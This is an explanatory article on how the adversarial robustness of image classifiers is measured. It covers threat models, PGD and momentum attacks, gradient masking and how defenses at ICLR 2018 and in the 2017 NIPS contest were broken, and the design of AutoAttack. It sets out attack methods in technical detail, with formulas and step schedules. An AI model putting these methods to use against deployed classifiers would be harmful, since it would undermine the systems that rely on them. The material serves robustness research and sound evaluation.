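# Standardized evaluation of adversarial robustness: contests, guidelines, AutoAttack and RobustBench

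## What robust accuracy is and why it was overestimated

An adversarial example is an input deliberately made or altered to cause a machine learning model to give a wrong answer. The standard target is an image classifier, a model that assigns photographs labels such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the label changes. Researchers have also built adversarial examples for speech recognition, malware detection and reading comprehension, but most work on measuring resistance to them concerns images.

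Since adversarial examples were discovered in deep neural networks in 2013, researchers have proposed many models, training methods and added components as defenses against them. Most of these defenses scored well at first, but their scores fell sharply, sometimes to zero, when other researchers attacked them more carefully. In their guidelines for such tests, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) attribute much of this to the difficulty of testing defenses.

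### Threat models and budgets

Calling a model "robust" means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

An attacker may want the model to output any wrong label or a specific one. A malware author, for instance, gains only when the model classifies a malicious program as harmless. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker has no access to its internals. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

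The attacker's change to an image is usually limited by one number, the perturbation budget ε. If the image is a list of pixel values, the change is a list δ of the same length. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no entry of δ may exceed ε in absolute value. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) may not exceed ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defenses, uses budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, its ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

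Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by as much as 8. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker can instead concentrate the change in a few values. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, ε = 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range and leave the rest alone, or change all of them by a little over 2 out of 255.

Real attackers don't observe such limits, and a model that resists small pixel changes can still fail when someone rotates the picture. Researchers usually defend the setup as a minimum test. Carlini and colleagues consider it almost certain that a model that fails here will also fail under more realistic threat models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call it a "toy" problem and judge it still largely unsolved.

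### Why nobody can read off the true number

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Because the threat model also allows leaving an input unchanged, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy is hard to measure exactly because a model must classify every allowed version of an image correctly, and there are too many versions to test. A small photograph has 3,072 pixel values, each with up to 17 permitted settings (unchanged, or moved up or down by 1 to 8). That gives up to 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions, a number with about 3,780 digits.

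Cleverer methods exploit the structure of the network. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive number through and turn a negative one into zero. Once the solver fixes each unit as "on" or "off", the whole network becomes linear and easy to check. But a network with n units has 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and in the worst case the solver has to go through all of them, according to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also give a fast method for a huge family of other hard problems. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes that an exact check of a single input on a network with 300 hidden units can take a few hours. It also proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of about ln n of the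 smallest successful change, as measured by the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes.

Evaluators estimate robust accuracy by attacking the model and counting the inputs it still classifies correctly. A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, but when an attack fails, a better one might still have worked. The share of inputs that survive is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the weaker the attack, the further this bound can be above the true value. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving, for some inputs, that no allowed change can alter the model's answer, though according to Croce and colleagues this bound is often far below the true value.

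Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as its average loss at the worst allowed version of each input minus its average loss at the version the attack produces. Loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The difference is never negative, so the error always makes the model look more robust than it is. Ordinary test accuracy has no such bias. It may be too high or too low by chance, which more test data will fix, but more data will not fix the error from a weak attack.

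### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it. Each step computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then returns the image to the allowed region if the step has taken it outside. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8, with α = 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 and increases at every step reaches 108 after four steps.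 The fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108.

The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε. PGD takes many smaller steps, and evaluators usually start it from several random points inside the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images, and the attack ended at almost the same loss nearly every time. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The conjecture helped make PGD the default, and accuracy under PGD remains a common measure of robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes this measure as a standard benchmark that is very sensitive to how the evaluator configures the attack.

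PGD can also be used to defend a model. In adversarial training, PGD generates adversarial examples against the current model throughout training, and the model learns to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and over 89% on the handwritten digits of MNIST against the strongest attacks they tried.

### Gradient masking

PGD searches for adversarial examples by following the gradient of the loss, so it needs a gradient that indicates how to change the input. If a defense rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before classification, the loss becomes a step function of the input. Its gradient is zero on each step, so PGD has no direction to follow and stays where it started. The evaluator then records the model as robust, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

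Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the term gradient masking for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. Defensive distillation, a well-regarded defense at the time, stopped the fast gradient sign method when they applied the attack directly to the defended model. They then trained a substitute model on the defended model's answers, built adversarial examples on the substitute, and used them against the original. This transfer attack worked at every setting of the defense they tried, presumably because distillation had done little more than flatten the gradients near the training points.

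Masking can also arise unintentionally. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied an ImageNet classifier that earlier researchers had trained on single-step attacks. It got 26.6% of the images wrong under a single-step attack that used its own gradients, but 36.3% wrong when the attack images were built on a different, undefended network. If the classifier were really robust, an attack that ignored its internals would not have done better than one that used them. Training on single-step attacks can make a model robust, but in this case it had instead curved the loss surface so sharply around each image that a single gradient step no longer found an effective attack.

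Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assembled the two remedies that have since become standard.

One technique, called expectation over transformation, deals with randomness. Some defenses resize the image at random or switch off random parts of the network, so the gradient from any single run is mostly noise. The attacker runs the defense several times on the same image, averages the gradients and steps along the average. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. With ten runs per step, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% on one defense that randomly dropped neurons. The technique is still in use. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 PGD steps with 20-sample averaging to test defenses that clean an image with a generative model before classifying it.

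The other remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation, deals with parts that have no usable gradient, such as the rounding step above. A network computes its answer in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass. The attacker keeps the forward pass unchanged but, in the backward pass, replaces the part that has no usable gradient with a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. For a denoiser or JPEG compression, whose output closely resembles its input, the replacement can be the identity function, which amounts to skipping the component when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example. Using the replacement in both passes works far less well, or not at all, because the attacker is then attacking a different model.

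### The ICLR 2018 defenses

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on the defenses that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted for 2018. They took the nine papers that argued for white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. Of those seven, the new attacks defeated six completely and one partially, and they did so within the threat model that each paper had set for itself. (One of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples whose inventors had not proposed it as a defense.)

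For several of these defenses, the table gives the accuracy their inventors reported and the accuracy that remained under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues.

| Defense | Images | Reported by its inventors | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each pixel value becomes a string of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
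| Input transformations, best variants | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (a generative model cleans the image) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The two papers that did not rely on masking both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that either paper claimed. For the defense in the second row, adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, so adding the encoding made the model less robust while raising its published score to 80%. The paper that introduced the encoding had already reported that adversarial examples transferred from another model lowered accuracy to 67%, which was a warning that the 80% figure was too high.

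These overestimates could arise without bad faith. The inventors had tested their defenses against attacks, in several cases ones they had designed themselves. But one team had tested a randomized defense with a single gradient step, and another had dismissed a stronger attack on its random resizing as "computationally impossible", though it turned out to be feasible.

Uesato and colleagues reached much the same conclusion at about the same time with a different attack. It estimates gradients by changing the image slightly in random directions and measuring how the output changes, rather than taking them from the model. The attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10%, and that of an ImageNet defense called the high-level guided denoiser from 75% to 0%. Because two different methods broke PixelDefend, its low accuracy is hard to attribute to a peculiarity of either one.

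### Three scores from the same attacks

Since no single attack is best against every model, a careful evaluator runs several, and then has to turn the results into one number. Take ten images that a model classifies correctly. Attack A fools it on images 1 and 2. Attack B fools it on images 2 to 5. Accuracy is 80% under A and 60% under B, and there are three ways to combine them:

- The average over the attacks is 70%.
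- The worst single attack leaves 60%.
- The per-example worst case, which counts an image as robust only if every attack on it fails, is 50%, because A or B succeeds on each of images 1 to 5.

Only the per-example worst case assumes an attacker who can try both attacks on an image and keep whichever works. The average is the hardest to justify, because adding a useless attack raises it. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library for such tests, argued for the per-example rule and showed how misleading the worst single attack can be. If each of 100 attacks succeeds on a different one of 100 images and fails on the rest, accuracy is 99% under the worst single attack and 0% under the per-example worst case.

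Real attacks overlap much more than that, and Carlini and colleagues observe that in practice the worst single attack often comes close to the per-example figure. The rule also assumes that the attacker can test attacks beforehand. A white-box attacker can do this on a private copy of the model, but someone with one try at a live system may not be able to. Still, anyone who runs a contest or leaderboard has to choose one of the three scores, and the choice matters in every comparison of defenses since 2017 because it determines how much credit a defense gets for stopping some attacks while failing against others.

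## The contests of 2017 and 2018

In 2017 Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, organized a contest in which participants attacked defenses built by others. The contest was part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, and ran on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) contains the organizers' account and several of the top teams' descriptions of their own entries.

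The organizers wanted to solve the problem of researchers testing their own work. Researchers who propose a defense usually also pick the attacks that test it, so a defense that survives may be strong or may not have been tested against the right attack. Similarly, a researcher's new attack may have succeeded only because the defense was badly implemented. Kurakin and colleagues argued that even a suite of attacks is not enough if the defense's inventor prepared the suite in advance. In a contest, independent teams write the attacks and want them to work. The organizers considered this less conclusive than a mathematical proof, but a much better simulation of real security than a self-test.

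### How the 2017 contest worked

The contest had three tracks. In the non-targeted attack track, contestants submitted programs that altered images to make an unknown classifier mislabel them. In the targeted track, the programs had to make the classifier give a particular wrong label, which the organizers chose for each image. In the defense track, contestants submitted classifiers. The organizers ran every attack on every image, then every defense on every altered image.

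The organizers wanted photographs that no contestant could have tuned a program to, but that existing ImageNet classifiers could handle. They therefore collected pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, labeled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave contestants 1,000 of these for development and kept another 5,000 secret to score the final round.

For each batch of 100 images, the organizers drew an ℓ∞ budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 and passed it to the attack programs. They then projected each program's output back into the allowed region, so no attack could gain by exceeding the budget. Each program had 500 seconds per batch, and several of the best attacks used most of that time. The winning non-targeted attack took a median of 423 seconds and the third-placed one 497. The limit kept computing costs down, but real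 attackers don't face one. Athalye and colleagues argue that artificially restricting an attacker's computing power is not meaningful, since a defense that only takes longer to break is no more robust.

The most important restriction was that attackers could neither see the defenses nor send them test images, so they had to rely on transfer attacks from their own models.

A defense d received the score

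score(d) = 1 / (|A| · N) · Σₐ Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

where A is the set of attacks, N the number of images, Iₖ the k-th image and yₖ its correct label. The square bracket equals 1 if the defense labels the altered image a(Iₖ) correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The score is thus the defense's average accuracy over all attacks. A non-targeted attack's score was the share of wrong answers it caused, averaged over all defenses, while a targeted attack scored only when the defense gave the chosen label. The organizers left out programs that crashed or ran out of time on some images when they scored the other side.

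The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses. The published point totals imply that 145 of the 156 attacks counted, so each defense had to classify 725,000 altered images.

### Average and worst case

After the contest, the organizers also computed each defense's accuracy against the single attack that lowered it most. The results were considerably different by this measure, as a few entries show.

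| Rank | Entry | Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | Neural network that removes adversarial noise | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | Random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | erko | Median filter that smooths the image | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | Random changes to the image | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organizers' best baseline | Adversarial training with several networks | 77.3% | 1.9% |

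The entry ranked 24th out of 107 had the highest worst-case score, 53.6%. Even that figure may overstate its robustness, because it measures accuracy against only the single most effective attack. The per-example worst case, which counts an example as correct only if the defense classifies it correctly under every attack, can only be equal or lower.

Because the average covered 145 attacks, a single attack that cut a defense's accuracy from 100% to 11.8% would lower its average by only 0.6 percentage points. The average also included the targeted attacks, which the organizers found much weaker than the non-targeted ones. The best targeted attack produced the chosen label 40% of the time, and every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defense. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the organizers also deliberately chose images that were easy to classify, and the baseline in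 the last row classified 97.9% of the unaltered ones correctly in the first development round.

Tramèr and colleagues had built that baseline, training it partly on adversarial examples made with other, fixed networks so that training couldn't lower the loss just by making the model's gradients misleading. It won the first development round with 95.3%, ahead of 69 other entries. After they published it, most later defenses built on it, and attackers could compute its gradients directly. In the final round the same model scored 77.3% on average and 1.9% against its worst attack. The images were different, but most of the drop probably came from better attacks and from the model's publication. Scores in such a contest therefore depend on who else entered and which models they could download.

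The 24th-placed entry also used the published model, but randomly changed each image first. Tramèr and colleagues cite it as evidence that defenses trained with their method did better in the worst case. That seems fair for this entry, which faced attacks aimed at the published model. But the 1.9% for the model on its own suggests that the training was not enough without the random changes.

### The winning methods

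TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its defense put a denoiser, a network trained to remove adversarial noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They first trained the denoiser to restore the original pixel values. It removed part of the noise, but the classifier's later layers amplified the rest. At a budget of 4, on attacks computed on the classifier alone, accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%. They then trained the denoiser to minimize ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁ instead, where x is the clean image, x̂ the denoised one and f the output of one of the classifier's last layers. With this objective, the pixels of the denoised image could differ from the original as long as f was nearly the same for both images.

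For the attack tracks, the team had to make adversarial examples that transfer. An attack that takes many gradient steps on one model tends to exploit quirks of that model, and the result often fails on others. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running sum of past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

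The first line divides the new gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so every step carries equal weight, and adds the result to the previous total g. The factor μ sets how much of that total to keep, and the team used μ = 1, which keeps all of it. The image then moves by α = ε/T in each of T steps, so it cannot leave the allowed region. The direction changes less from step to step because it depends on all the gradients so far. With a budget of 16, adversarial examples built on one standard network, Inception v3, fooled another, Inception v4, on 48.8% of images, compared with 22.8% without momentum.

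The team also attacked several models at once, reasoning that an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool an unknown one. They averaged the networks' logits, the raw class scores before they are converted to probabilities, and followed the gradient of the combined model. In one test, an attack built on three networks fooled a fourth on 87.9% of images. The non-targeted contest entry used eight networks, including the published baseline that many defenses relied on. However, an attack built on six other networks, without using the baseline, fooled it on only 23.3% of images.

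### White-box attacks on the top defenses

The winning denoiser failed against white-box attacks. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) used the team's released code and trained model to run ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. They needed no special technique because the denoiser is itself a neural network with usable gradients. At a budget of 4/255, the smallest in the contest, accuracy fell to 0%, and they could make the model assign any wrong label they chose to every image. Uesato and colleagues had already tested the denoiser and found it ineffective.

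Liao and colleagues reported good results against what they called white-box attacks. But they computed those attacks on the classifier alone, then passed the images through the denoiser. They concede in a footnote that the proper name is "oblivious attacks", meaning attacks by someone who doesn't know there is a defense. Athalye and Carlini object that security against such an attacker is of little use. Carlini had helped define this category in earlier work to show that some defenses failed even against an extremely weak attacker. Even a black-box attacker may know that a denoiser is in place and lack only its exact parameters.

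The second-placed defense relied on random resizing and padding. The technique's inventors had tested it with an attack tuned to a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and the images this attack produced worked poorly on other patterns. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged gradients over the full range of patterns. This reduced the technique's accuracy under attack from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the defense failed in all ten runs.

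But they tested the method on an ordinary classifier, while the contest entry used the published baseline and averaged its answers over 30 random versions of each image. Their result therefore doesn't give the entry's exact white-box accuracy. The baseline probably wouldn't have helped much, since Tramèr and colleagues themselves found that the kind of training it used doesn't protect against white-box attacks with many steps.

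The organizers set out to measure resistance to attackers without access, so none of this shows that they miscounted. Liao and colleagues argue that such resistance is more useful because white-box attacks are less likely in practice. Kurakin and colleagues concluded only that practical systems might achieve reasonable robustness in the black-box case. But the winner's 11.8% also came from a black-box attack, by someone who had never seen the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini report that, in their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too. The 95.3% is best read as the winner's accuracy against a typical contestant in October 2017.

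A follow-up at the same conference in 2018 gave attackers more access. According to *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), each attack could query the model up to 1,000 times per image but received only the final label. The organizers also dropped the fixed limit on perturbation size. For each image, they took the smallest ℓ2 change with which any of the five best attacks fooled the model. The model's score was the median of these distances.

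### The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge

In September 2018, another group at Google Brain, joined by Paul Christiano of OpenAI, proposed a contest with no perturbation budget (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*). They wanted models that never make a confident mistake on any image an attacker finds or makes.

With no limit on how much an image could be altered, the organizers could no longer assume that it kept its original label, so people had to judge every image. This required a task on which people agree, and the organizers chose telling birds from bicycles. People do this reliably, and ordinary classifiers can reach perfect accuracy on normal test images, but the task is hard to solve with hand-written rules.

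A model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Abstaining on an attacker's image was always acceptable. To stop defenders from submitting a model that abstained on everything, the organizers required it to label at least 80% of a private set of clean images and make no mistakes on the ones it labeled.

Attackers could submit any picture, including their own photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models. At least three human judges would look at each one, and all had to be certain that it showed a bird and no bicycle, or the reverse. The object also had to be complete, unobstructed and real rather than a toy or a drawing. If the model then gave the other label, the attacker had broken it. A defender who found the picture ambiguous could appeal to a review board.

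The planned contest was fully white-box, so attackers would get the model's weights, code and training code. It had no closing date, an idea later used in a different form in the RobustBench leaderboard. Each week the organizers would publish the new attacks, and any new defense would have to withstand every adversarial example from earlier weeks. Half of the prize money would go to attackers, and the other half to the first defense that remained unbroken for 90 days after the organizers or its own team offered a small reward for breaking it.

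A single confirmed mistake would end a defense's run, so averaging could not hide the effect of a strong attack, as it had in 2017. But the contest would no longer produce an accuracy figure for comparing two broken defenses. Lasting 90 days without a confirmed mistake would be evidence of robustness only to the extent that capable people had spent that time attacking the defense, which would depend on the size of the prize and on how many other defenses they could attack instead.

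### The warm-up

In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) announced an open, two-sided contest with prizes. The contest would start only after someone had beaten a warm-up round with fixed attacks.

The warm-up had three attacks. A spatial attack tried a grid of rotations and shifts on each image. SPSA, an ℓ∞ attack, estimated gradients from the model's outputs, as Uesato and colleagues had done. The boundary attack used only the model's final decisions, moving along the border between the two classes to find an adversarial example close to the original image in ℓ2 distance.

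Brown and colleagues expected people to beat these attacks without solving the real problem, and gave an example of such a defense. It adds a little random noise to the image and then rounds the model's output to exactly 0 or 1. The noise keeps shifting the decision boundary, so the boundary attack cannot track it. The rounding leaves SPSA with no gradient to estimate, which is the simplest form of gradient masking. The defense takes only a few lines of code and stops both attacks completely, but it does not work against the spatial attack, which tries every rotation and shift on its grid.

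The organizers' scoreboard gave accuracy at 80% coverage, which means that each model could abstain on up to a fifth of the images. These were its leading entries for the bird-or-bicycle task, with "corruptions" standing for ordinary image damage rather than an attack:

| Entry | Date | Clean | Corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
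| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Google Brain, ImageNet classifier | September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Google Brain, bird-or-bicycle classifier | October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

Undefended classifiers did well on clean photographs but failed almost completely against SPSA and the boundary attack. Fifteen months after the announcement, Qin and Uesato had a perfect score in every column. Uesato had also led the work that introduced SPSA for testing defenses. The entry's name, LLR_ADV_TRAIN, suggests that it used adversarial training rather than a trick with noise and rounding. A perfect score against three known attacks could not show how the model would do against new ones, which the open contest was meant to test.

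The organizers announced that they were verifying the entry with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. There appears to be no public record that the contest opened or that anyone won the defender's prize. The project's code is now under the account of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, an entry in Good First Issue's catalogue of open-source projects.

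## The 2019 guidelines and AutoAttack

A contest tests only the defenses entered in it, so other researchers still had to test their own. In February 2019, nine researchers, including two organizers of the 2017 contest, published guidelines for doing this. In them, Carlini and colleagues advise researchers who have built a defense to try as hard as they can to show that it doesn't work.

Inventors should test their defenses with adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed for a particular defense by someone who knows how it works. Running well-known attacks at their default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those settings on older defenses. Inventors should ask why their defense might stop an existing attack, then change the attack, for example by using a different loss function, until that reason no longer applies.

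### Four checks on an attack

The guidelines also contain a long checklist. Four of its items, which Athalye and colleagues had listed in an earlier form, rest on facts that hold for every model. If a test result contradicts one of these facts, the attack is failing, and the defense may not be strong.

- An attack with many steps should succeed at least as often as an attack with one step. If it doesn't, it is probably getting stuck partway, or its step size is wrong.
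- White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box attacks. If an attack without gradients does better, the defense is probably masking its gradients.
- A larger perturbation budget should never help the defender, since every change within a budget of 4/255 is also within a budget of 8/255. If accuracy rises with the budget, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist.
- An attack with no limit on the change should succeed every time. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 already lets the attacker turn any picture solid gray, so no model can do better than guessing. If a model still seems to, something is blocking the attack.

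A defense's developers can misread such a check. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defense that combined several networks. Its developers plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and took the steep fall as evidence that the defense did not mask gradients. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is impossible under a working attack. The cause was a numerically unstable series of logarithms in the code. Removing them and using a better attack reduced accuracy at the usual budget from a reported 57% to under 5%.

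Carlini and colleagues ask readers not to follow their list mechanically and warn that it is "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could pass every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses of the time, doesn't satisfy all of them.

In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) nonetheless went through the checks one by one in an appendix and concluded that their evaluation was trustworthy. Their highest score, 79% on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD, came from a model built on adversarial interpolation training. This method, by Zhang and Xu, alters each training image with a single gradient step so that the network's internal features for it differ more from those of another, randomly chosen image. For the checks, Jiang and colleagues cite only experiments on their other models.

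According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defense papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But they circumvented all thirteen of the defenses they selected from leading conferences. The defenses' developers had often reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defense without changing it to fit their own.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They blamed the lack of a test that works without being tuned for each defense. Instead of calling for more carefully designed adaptive attacks, they proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that runs with the same settings on every model.

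### Auto-PGD

Standard PGD requires the user to choose a step size, and a bad choice can make a weak model look robust. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss soon stops rising, so running the attack for longer adds little. They designed Auto-PGD to adjust the step size during the attack. Its only setting is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each step computes

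zₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + η · sign( ∇ₓL(xₖ, y) ) ]

xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + 0.75 · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ]

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size η. The second moves the image three quarters of the way to the resulting point and adds a quarter of the previous move. This momentum steadies the attack while its steps are large.

The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the allowed region. With a budget of ε = 8, an ordinary PGD step of this size could move a pixel from 8 below its original value to 8 above.

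In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, this means 16 or fewer of the 22 steps.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

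The second condition detects cycles. An attack that gains a little on three steps and loses it all on the fourth satisfies the 75% rule indefinitely without making progress.

Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step size, it restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps make the search more local, which makes most sense around the best point found. The gaps between checkpoints shrink from 22 steps to 6, so the attack spends a long time exploring the allowed region before it starts refining what it has found. With a budget of 8, halving at every checkpoint would take the step size from 16 to 1/16.

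Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes each, on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the standard cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. On most of the others, a constant step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that following the gradient works poorly on these models' loss surfaces, so huge steps, which amount to a partly guided random search, do better.

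The average gain was small, however. The best single version of PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00%. When Croce and Hein also replaced the loss, the average fell to 48.53%.

### The DLR loss

Cross-entropy is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct class y. Its gradient is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σᵢ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

where zᵢ is the logit of class i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the model is almost certain of the correct class, then 1 − p_y and every pᵢ in the sum are close to zero, and a computer may round them to exactly zero.

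Suppose a model with three classes gives an image the logits (10, 6, 2), and the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, which leaves a small but usable gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change their order, so the model still gives the same answer for every image and has exactly the same adversarial examples. But the probability of the second class is now about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁷⁴, far below the smallest positive number that the usual single-precision arithmetic can represent. The computed gradient is zero and PGD stops moving, although the sign of even a tiny gradient would have been enough.

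A defender can cause this without meaning to. Pang and colleagues (2020) proposed training a network to place each image's features near a fixed center for its class. Tramèr and colleagues found that the resulting model's largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant helped their attack only a little. When they attacked the distances to the centers directly, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5%.

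Croce and Hein wanted a loss that would work on such models without anyone having to notice the problem first. Their difference of logits ratio, or DLR, is

DLR(x, y) = − ( z_y − maxᵢ zᵢ ) / ( z_π₁ − z_π₃ )

where the maximum runs over the wrong classes, and z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the logits (10, 6, 2), the value is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. For (1000, 600, 200), it is −400/800, which is again −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit makes no difference either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive when it is wrong.

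The numerator of DLR alone is an older loss by Carlini and Wagner. It involves no probabilities that can vanish, but rescaling the logits still changes its size. In the comparison on 43 models, attacking with this loss left a model's accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacking with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

DLR also has a targeted form, used to push an image toward one chosen wrong class. The numerator becomes the gap between the correct class's logit and the target's, and the denominator becomes the largest logit minus the average of the third- and fourth-largest. If the denominator were left unchanged, a target that ranked third would make it equal to the numerator, and the loss would stay at −1, leaving the attack no gradient to follow.

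### Four attacks and one score

AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two older attacks that search in different ways:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy makes one run with no particular wrong class in mind. Cross-entropy keeps pushing down the model's confidence in the correct class, which helps against randomized defenses, where an image that only just fools the model may fail on the next try.
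- Targeted Auto-PGD with DLR makes nine runs, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes. Aiming at one class at a time usually works better than aiming at none, in one case by more than 12 points.
- Targeted FAB also tries nine classes, but looks for the smallest change that reaches each one.
- Square Attack searches at random and makes up to 5,000 queries to the model. It uses no gradients.

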